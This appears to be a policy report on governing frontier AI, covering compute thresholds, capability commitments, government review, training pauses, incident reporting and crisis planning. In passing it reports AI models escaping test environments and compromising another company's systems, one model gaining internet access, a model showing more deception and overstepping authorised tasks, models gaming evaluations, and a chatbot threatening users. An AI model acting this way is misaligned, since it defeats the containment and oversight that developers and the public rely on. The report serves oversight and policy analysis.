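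The count is a simple filter that picks out the few models worth a closer look, but neither figure marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. The filter works without anyone having to name a dangerous ability, which is an advantage when the ability is one that nobody expected.

The filter depends on the most capable models taking the most compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by disclosing that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. Its author fears that international agreements based on monitoring large computing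 clusters will miss dangerous training runs. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

Part of this was known by March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, although the company expected much bigger models later. The consequences are larger now. A leading model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the European threshold but below the Californian one. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years.

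Training compute also does not measure what happens after training. Tillman (2026) describes, in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, models that keep improving when users let them use more computation on a task than they ever used on a single task in training. Xavier (2026) concludes, in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, that rules tied to training scale alone are likely to be incomplete.

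Defenders of compute thresholds reply that developers know how much compute a model will use before training ends. According to the AI Act's preamble, companies can tell early whether a model will cross the threshold because they have to reserve the computers in advance. On 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about a month. A regulator can ask questions during that month, whereas testing can't begin until there is a model to test. Crossing the European threshold also creates only a presumption that a model poses the risk. The Commission can add a model below the threshold, and a developer can contest the presumption for a model above it.

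This is a good defence of a filter with mild consequences, because a harmless model that crosses the line only brings its developer some extra testing and paperwork. It would only weakly support a ban above 10²⁶ operations or a decision to ignore every model below that. Legislators could also apply the rules to whole companies, since Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can need enormous amounts for experiments even if each finished model takes fairly little.

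Another possible trigger is the loss. Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss falls when algorithms improve, so it avoids one weakness of counting operations. But it is measured in the initial training, and Kaplan objects that it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still produce a much more capable model.

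### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous ability in advance and promises a response if a model acquires it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. In one test, novices would work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and testers would measure how much more often those with the model succeeded.

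Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that people who disagree about the pace of AI progress can accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks the ability in question is decades away expects the commitment to require little until then. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025.

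OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dating from April 2025, has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows how the company applied the higher threshold to its Astra model in August 2026:

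| Part of the commitment | What the framework provides | What happened with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | In cybersecurity, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | OpenAI suspected that Astra had this ability |
| Test | Evaluations of the model's abilities | Early results suggested that Astra might meet the threshold |
| Safety margin | No fixed number; staff judge the evidence | On 7 August, OpenAI decided that "may" was enough to act on |
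| Response | Safeguards during development | Stricter isolation, monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and a halt to work that did not yet meet the new standard |

An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework asks for risks to be "sufficiently" reduced, which leaves much to judgement. A safety margin also matters, because a company that waited for proof that Astra had crossed the line would have trained and tested it under the old safeguards until then.

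Astra's ability was on OpenAI's list, but an unlisted ability triggers no response, however dangerous it is, and a listed one can still cause trouble below its threshold. Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Claude Mythos Preview was based on staff judgement, not its policy. The decision was probably sound, but nobody could have relied on it beforehand because Anthropic had not committed to it.

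Commitments of this kind also need accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy warns that capability tests are not on track to be reliable enough to support them. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. METR's Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Tillman adds that if a model keeps improving with more computation, a tester who spends $1,000 on a task may miss what a government could do by spending $1 million.

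Critics also object that each company writes its own thresholds. According to Xavier, the voluntary frameworks differ in scope, thresholds and enforceability. One company could therefore judge a model too dangerous to release while another would judge the same model acceptable, and a company under commercial pressure can revise its own thresholds.

Outsiders can't reliably tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Even METR, which had unusually deep access for its assessment of Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That is better than a company's assurance alone, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

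OpenAI now calls for mandatory national rules based on capability, and supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. The company has a commercial reason to want such rules, because they would also bind its competitors. They would still address the complaint about differing thresholds. They would address the complaint about confirmation only if auditors could see the raw evidence and report their findings to a regulator.

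### Government access before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and, as its title suggests, treats the result as licensing in practice.

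The text gives the administration's argument some support, since nobody has to apply for permission under the order. The action against Anthropic also used a separate legal power and lasted 19 days. But the critics are right that a developer who has watched the government remove a competitor's best products will think hard before refusing a "voluntary" request. The arrangement still falls short of a licensing system, because a licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that details of the review process were not public, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

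By 12 June, officials had a good deal of evidence about hacking. Anthropic had briefed them on Mythos Preview in April, and tests published by the end of May had shown a large advance in writing exploits, though not what the model could do against well-defended targets. The companies' private warnings about cryptography began in the summer, but the public doesn't know whether they came before the order to Anthropic. Because the government keeps its testing process secret, it is hard for outsiders to judge how much any of this influenced the Commerce Department, or what had changed by 1 July.

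Even if the decision was correct, the secrecy prevents other developers from learning which abilities or safeguards would lead to the same treatment. Officials may have good reasons to withhold an attack method, but they could publish the kind of risk, the standard of evidence and the conditions for lifting an order without revealing the method.

Early access can help governments find unexpected abilities because their specialists may look for things that a company would not. A codebreaking agency, for example, knows which mathematical results would matter to it. A review in the 30 days before release would still miss some of the danger. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, more than a month before the April announcement, so a review tied to release could have begun after internal use did. Abilities can also emerge later, as when two changes to its settings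 nearly tripled GPT-5.6's score on a set of puzzle games.

Officials can use an export-control order to address abilities that appear after a model's release, because the order doesn't require a threshold set in advance. It works only if the developer has kept the model on its own servers.

### Pausing training and shelving a release

OpenAI stopped or slowed work on its own models several times in 2026:

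| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that models in testing got out of their restricted environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and is keeping its largest planned run on hold |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
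| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | The September pause ends |
| November | OpenAI releases a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra |

The August pause followed an incident and worrying early test results. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the September pause, which followed another incident. The pauses show that a large developer can stop expensive work at short notice, but they don't show that OpenAI could predict the behaviour.

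According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are tendencies rather than capabilities, so a release rule based only on capability could have allowed its release. A developer also needs to be able to block a release based on tests of how the model behaves when nobody asks it to misbehave.

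OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers around them. The company tests alignment and watches behaviour closely before and during use by staff. For public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

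Reviewing a model before staff use it is clearly better than reviewing it only before public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European laws, mainly covers released models, and internal ones only in some cases, but the July and September incidents both happened before release.

OpenAI says it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but how much this helps depends on how soon the order comes. Under the August monitoring rules, staff aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity being detected, and had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. An AI agent can do a lot in an hour, so the November rules include an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This helps only with behaviour that the monitors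 recognise.

OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* bases these on the "safety case", a structured argument from evidence used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company concedes that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An engineer can list the ways a valve might fail, but a developer's list for a new model may be incomplete. The safety case has to allow for that, for instance by showing that the barriers would hold against a model considerably better at hacking than the tests suggest.

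OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, and reports that these measures have come at great cost and delayed its research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that customers will wait longer for new agents. A company that pauses alone also gives its competitors time to catch up, which is one reason Pachocki and Kaplan are discussing measures that several laboratories could share.

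### Learning from incidents

Incident reports start from something that happened, so they can reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for with a benchmark. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to produce such evidence. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do, and gives the state information to check those disclosures. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York and Illinois that also combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

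It is difficult to decide which incidents developers should have to report. California's SB 53 requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Its definition of these incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously hurt, or of over $1 billion in damage. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked for a tougher one.

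A reporting threshold based on harm makes sense for punishing companies but not for learning from them. A regulator may learn as much about a model's abilities when it gets out of a test environment and does little damage as when it causes a disaster. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason. A better threshold would be based on surprise, so that a developer would have to report when a model did something its latest tests had indicated it could not do, or got past a barrier that should have held.

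A rule requiring companies to report incidents would produce many trivial reports that staff would need time to sort. It would also put companies with good monitoring at a disadvantage, because they would notice more incidents than careless companies and look worse. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by keeping near-miss reports confidential and penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself. A rising number of reports does not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the number can also rise when more people use the systems or developers monitor them better.

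### Public agencies that use AI

Civil servants may have to decide whether a tax office, a court or a hospital should use a model, but most will never decide whether one may be released. Approving a model for use is difficult because the supplier may replace it every few months, so the system an agency approved in January may behave differently in June.

Xavier proposes that public bodies sort each use of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the field and how easily a mistake can be reversed. They would also agree beforehand what should lead to tighter controls or suspension, and review the arrangements every three or six months. The proposal draws on earlier reports and research, but Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested it. Still, the emphasis on reversing mistakes is sensible, because an agency can judge how easily a mistake can be reversed without forecasting what the next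 model will do.

Suppose a benefits office wants a language model to help with applications. These are the questions it should settle before signing:

- **Which tasks may the system do?** It could summarise applications but not refuse them. Technical limits on its access to payment records are safer than an instruction in the prompt, because the underlying model can do far more than the office needs.
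- **Who announces a change?** The contract should require notice of new model versions, prompts and tools, and let the office keep the old version while it tests the new one.
- **What will staff measure?** They need a record of errors, complaints and successful appeals from before the system arrived, or they will have nothing to compare it with.
- **How can the office go back?** It needs people who can still do the work, and a procedure they have practised.

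The last question matters even if the system works perfectly. An office that relied on one of the two Anthropic models withdrawn on 12 June would have lost it for 19 days through no fault of its own.

Retesting after an update takes more cases than many offices would expect. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a check of 100 cases will turn up about four errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting the change reliably by comparing separate samples takes around 1,100 cases from each version. Running the same past cases through both versions takes less work, because staff read only the cases where the answers differ. If the versions disagree on 5% of 2,000 cases, staff have 100 to examine. This will not reveal errors that both versions make, so the office should also check some cases where they agree.

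Refusing the system has drawbacks too. If it would shorten the wait for 10,000 applicants by three weeks each, a year's delay means 30,000 extra weeks of waiting, much of it by people who are short of money. The office should compare the system's mistakes with those its staff already make. If a person checks every refusal and applicants can appeal quickly, starting with a small share of cases is probably better than waiting for a guarantee that no supplier can give.

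### Too early or too late

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Both problems occurred in 2026. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems only after its models had compromised another company's systems. In June, people who used Anthropic's two best models for harmless work lost access along with any who might have misused them. Withholding a model that is good at finding flaws can also hurt defenders, which is why Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

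The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. A rough measure such as training compute is good enough to trigger a duty to notify and test. A forced withdrawal needs stronger evidence, though officials can reasonably act on less if the order is short and they must justify extending it. Releasing a model's parameters deserves the most caution, because nobody can reverse it if someone later discovers a dangerous ability.

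Companies and agencies track some effects of releasing or delaying a system much more carefully than others. A developer knows how a delay affects its revenue, and an official knows who will be blamed for an accident. But patients or applicants who would have benefited from a system that was never released seldom know it, and neither do people whom a safeguard protected from an attack. Reviews of a pause or withdrawal should therefore record what testers found during it and who went without the system, so that the next decision isn't based only on fear of repeating the last mistake.

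## Planning for capabilities that no one can date

The evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late, is hardest to resolve for a capability that does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess.

### The case for waiting

When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote him among politicians, academics and investors who want strong evidence before governments commit to far-reaching rules.

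Kapoor and Narayanan explain how early action can do harm in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They object most to measures that bypass the legislature, rest on predicted harm, and restrict companies because other people might misuse their products. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals, and it investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

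They also expect restrictions on AI to weaken over time. If rivals can match a leading model within months, a government that wants to keep an ability scarce has to extend its controls, first to models that anyone can download and then perhaps to research. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the internet, software makers responded this way, and nobody banned computers. The companies paid people to report flaws, tested their code automatically and released fixes faster. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites.

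In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect models to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know how to make trials faster. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and those who treat the obstacles as permanent. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

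Kapoor and Narayanan's point about slow organisations is also a reason to start defensive work early. They acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new tool. A hospital that wants to replace its old software has to find the money, sign contracts and retrain staff. Governments find defensive work hard to organise because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while an order to a single AI company takes one decision.

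### The case for acting without proof

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and a clean record can be misleading. The Challenger space shuttle had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

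Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited demands for proof for years, insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify action. That history is a fair reason to question AI companies' motives, but it doesn't show that doubts about AI are insincere. Much of the uncertainty about AI's future abilities is real rather than invented by the companies.

The paper usefully distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Without such rules, companies have an incentive not to write dangers down, since a court could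 later use the documents against them.

They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States one. They answer the objection that paperwork leads to heavier regulation later by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, and mainly about restrictions on release. Kapoor and Narayanan also support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. But neither disclosure rules nor release restrictions repair a hospital's software, and to plan that work officials need to know how much time they have.

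### The adaptation buffer

The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, compares this decline to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect because soil contains traces of uranium. Permanently keeping a dangerous ability from terrorists would take similarly intrusive controls.

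Toner therefore proposes using the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help power companies secure their networks, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of openly available equivalents, or by forecasting the ability so that work starts before it appears. Toner is much less hopeful about using this strategy against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience adapting to that.

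Current estimates put the buffer at two to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares major open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same general score. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, was only 64 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete.

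For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeat the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and reports that it was broadly unchanged by December.

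*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that an open-weight model with exploit-writing ability similar to Claude Mythos Preview's arrived within about five months. In April, Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months. Defenders with early access used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though someone still has to fix each one and users have to install the fix.

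These figures mostly count from a model's public release or announcement. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in February, but those extra weeks did not help defenders who had not heard of it. There is no buffer if someone discovers a prompt or harness that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, because attackers and defenders then get the ability on the same day.

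### Eighteen months of work and eight months of warning

Suppose hospitals need 18 months to secure their systems against a new kind of AI-driven attack, and the buffer is 8 months. If the health ministry waits until a frontier model shows the ability, the hospitals will be exposed for 10 months. To avoid this, the ministry has to start at least 10 months before anyone has seen the ability.

Let each month of exposure cost 1 unit, and let starting early cost 2 units more than waiting, whether or not the ability ever arrives. If *p* is the chance that it arrives while the preparations are still useful, waiting costs 10*p* on average. Starting early is cheaper when 10*p* is greater than 2, so when the chance is above 20%. In general:

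threshold = extra cost of starting early / (monthly cost of exposure × (preparation time − buffer))

| Buffer | Exposed months, if preparation takes 18 | Start early if the chance is above | Exposed months, if preparation takes 12 | Start early if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 | 14% | 8 | 25% |
| 8 months | 10 | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 12 months | 6 | 33% | 0 | Never worth it |
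| 18 months | 0 | Never worth it | 0 | Never worth it |

With 18 months of preparation, a buffer of four months gives a threshold of 14% and one of seven months gives 18%, so measuring the buffer more precisely within that range would rarely change the decision. Preparation time affects the threshold more. Shortening preparation time by 10% raises the threshold from 20% to 24%, while lengthening the buffer by 10% raises it only to 22%. The ministry can also influence preparation time, whereas the buffer depends mostly on AI companies.

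Officials know the cost of exposure less well than any other number, and their estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a month of exposure costs 10 units, starting early is worthwhile at any chance above 2%, but if it costs 0.1 units, starting early is never worthwhile. A ministry that is unsure what to study first should therefore study what an attack would do to its hospitals.

Better forecasts have some value, but less than the cost of the preparation they might save. Suppose the chance is 30%, so the ministry starts early and pays 2 units. With a perfect forecast 10 months ahead of whether the ability was coming, the ministry would pay those 2 units only 30% of the time, or 0.6 on average, so the forecast would save 1.4. The saving is largest, at 1.6 units, when the chance is 20%, because starting early and waiting are then equally good choices. If the chance is 90%, the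 saving is only 0.2, because the ministry would nearly always have to prepare anyway.

A forecast also has to arrive in time. If a perfect forecast came only four months ahead, the ministry would still face six months of exposure after acting on it. With a 30% chance that the capability arrives, relying on that forecast would cost 2.4 units on average (30% of 8), more than the 2 units for starting at once, so the forecast would be worth nothing to the ministry. A developer's prediction just before a training run may well come too late.

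### When nobody agrees on the chance

The ministry's calculation depends on a probability that experts may put anywhere from 5% to 50%. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the people involved can't agree on how likely the important outcomes are.

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses Britain's experience as a warning. Officials correctly expected a pandemic, and pandemic influenza headed the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But their preparations for influenza did not allow for infected people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

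Planners have used a different approach for US defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection. It has five steps:

1. They write many scenarios, which they choose because they differ from each other and not because they are likely.
2. They list the available options and work out how each would perform in every scenario.
3. They look for options that do reasonably well in most scenarios, and for cheap protection against the worst ones.
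4. They agree on signposts, which are observable events that would make them change the plan.
5. They watch for the signposts and revise both the plan and the scenarios.

Xavier applies similar thinking to public agencies, whose rules should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up.

The health ministry could add a third option to its list. For 0.3 units, it could identify the weakest systems, draft contracts and test backups now, and do the rest once the ability appears. Suppose this cuts the remaining work from 18 months to 12. The total costs are then:

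| Scenario | Wait | Start small | Prepare fully now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability never arrives | 0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| It arrives, with a 12-month buffer | 6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| It arrives, with an 8-month buffer | 10 | 4.3 | 2 |
| It arrives, with a 4-month buffer | 14 | 8.3 | 2 |

No option is best in every row. But if the buffer is 8 months, starting small is cheapest on average for any chance of arrival between 5% and about 42%. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 40% can therefore agree on what to do this year. If the ministry is most worried about a short buffer, it should prepare fully now.

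A good signpost would let the ministry begin the remaining work before a frontier model has the complete ability. Tests that give partial credit are better for this. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed half the steps on average on AISI's simulated network before any model had completed a full takeover. But a signpost at half the steps would have given only about two months' extra warning, because Opus 4.6 came out in February and Mythos Preview in April.

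### Capability-based planning for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to plan for AI crises the way armed forces plan for wars whose course they can't predict, by working out which capabilities they must have in many different situations. A "capability" here is something a government can do, such as shutting down a model already in use.

Their method begins with a library of scenarios. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no questions in advance. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI system, and whether the system acts without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one.

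Next, raters judge every government capability against every scenario. They decide whether the capability is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

Finally, officials choose a decision rule, and the ratings show which capabilities satisfy it in the most scenarios. A "no-regret" rule counts cases where a capability helps without causing severe side effects. Other rules count only cases where the capability changes the course of the crisis, or only cases where it has no substitute.

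In the pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that result held up, a government could begin work before settling how much risk it was willing to accept. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, under which containing a deployed model came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

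Some of this agreement comes from how the team built the rules. Four of the five require a capability to be at least partly effective and differ only in their other conditions. The remaining rule, which broke the pattern, requires the highest effectiveness. A fairer test would include more rules with different effectiveness thresholds.

The pilot also suggests that improvisation won't be enough. The raters thought all but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they judged 12 of the 13 indispensable, so a government that had built 11 of those might still fail. As cheap first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators would work in an emergency.

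They treat their rankings as tentative, and readers have reason to do the same, because the raters were members of the research team judging actions that governments have mostly never taken. A full exercise would require thousands of judgements from outside experts. The method shows what a government would need, but not what it already has or when to start paying for the rest. To decide when to start, officials still need estimates of preparation time, buffer and cost, as in the hospital example.

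### Who chooses the scenarios

Robust planning can favour capabilities that suit whichever scenarios the planners happened to include. If eight of ten scenarios are cyberattacks, a capability that helps only against cyberattacks will look useful in 80% of possible futures. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of the United States, where 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used for emergency preparedness involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Giving every scenario equal weight does not avoid the problem, because it implicitly treats the kinds of event with more scenarios as more likely.

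They reply that planners can't remove this bias but can make it visible. Planners who announce the questions in advance and fill every combination can't quietly skew the list toward the danger they favour, and critics can see which questions are missing. The team also calculated separate rankings for each kind of crisis, so readers can check whether a capability's rank depends on just one of them.

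This answers the charge of stacking the list well, but it doesn't help with a danger outside all four kinds of crisis. Within those four, the team chose the more severe scenario when several fitted the same combination, and it acknowledges that its library suits a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. Governments could invite people who expect slow progress to write scenarios too, then see which capabilities stay near the top of the list. They would also have to repeat the exercise as AI changes. The American scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed.
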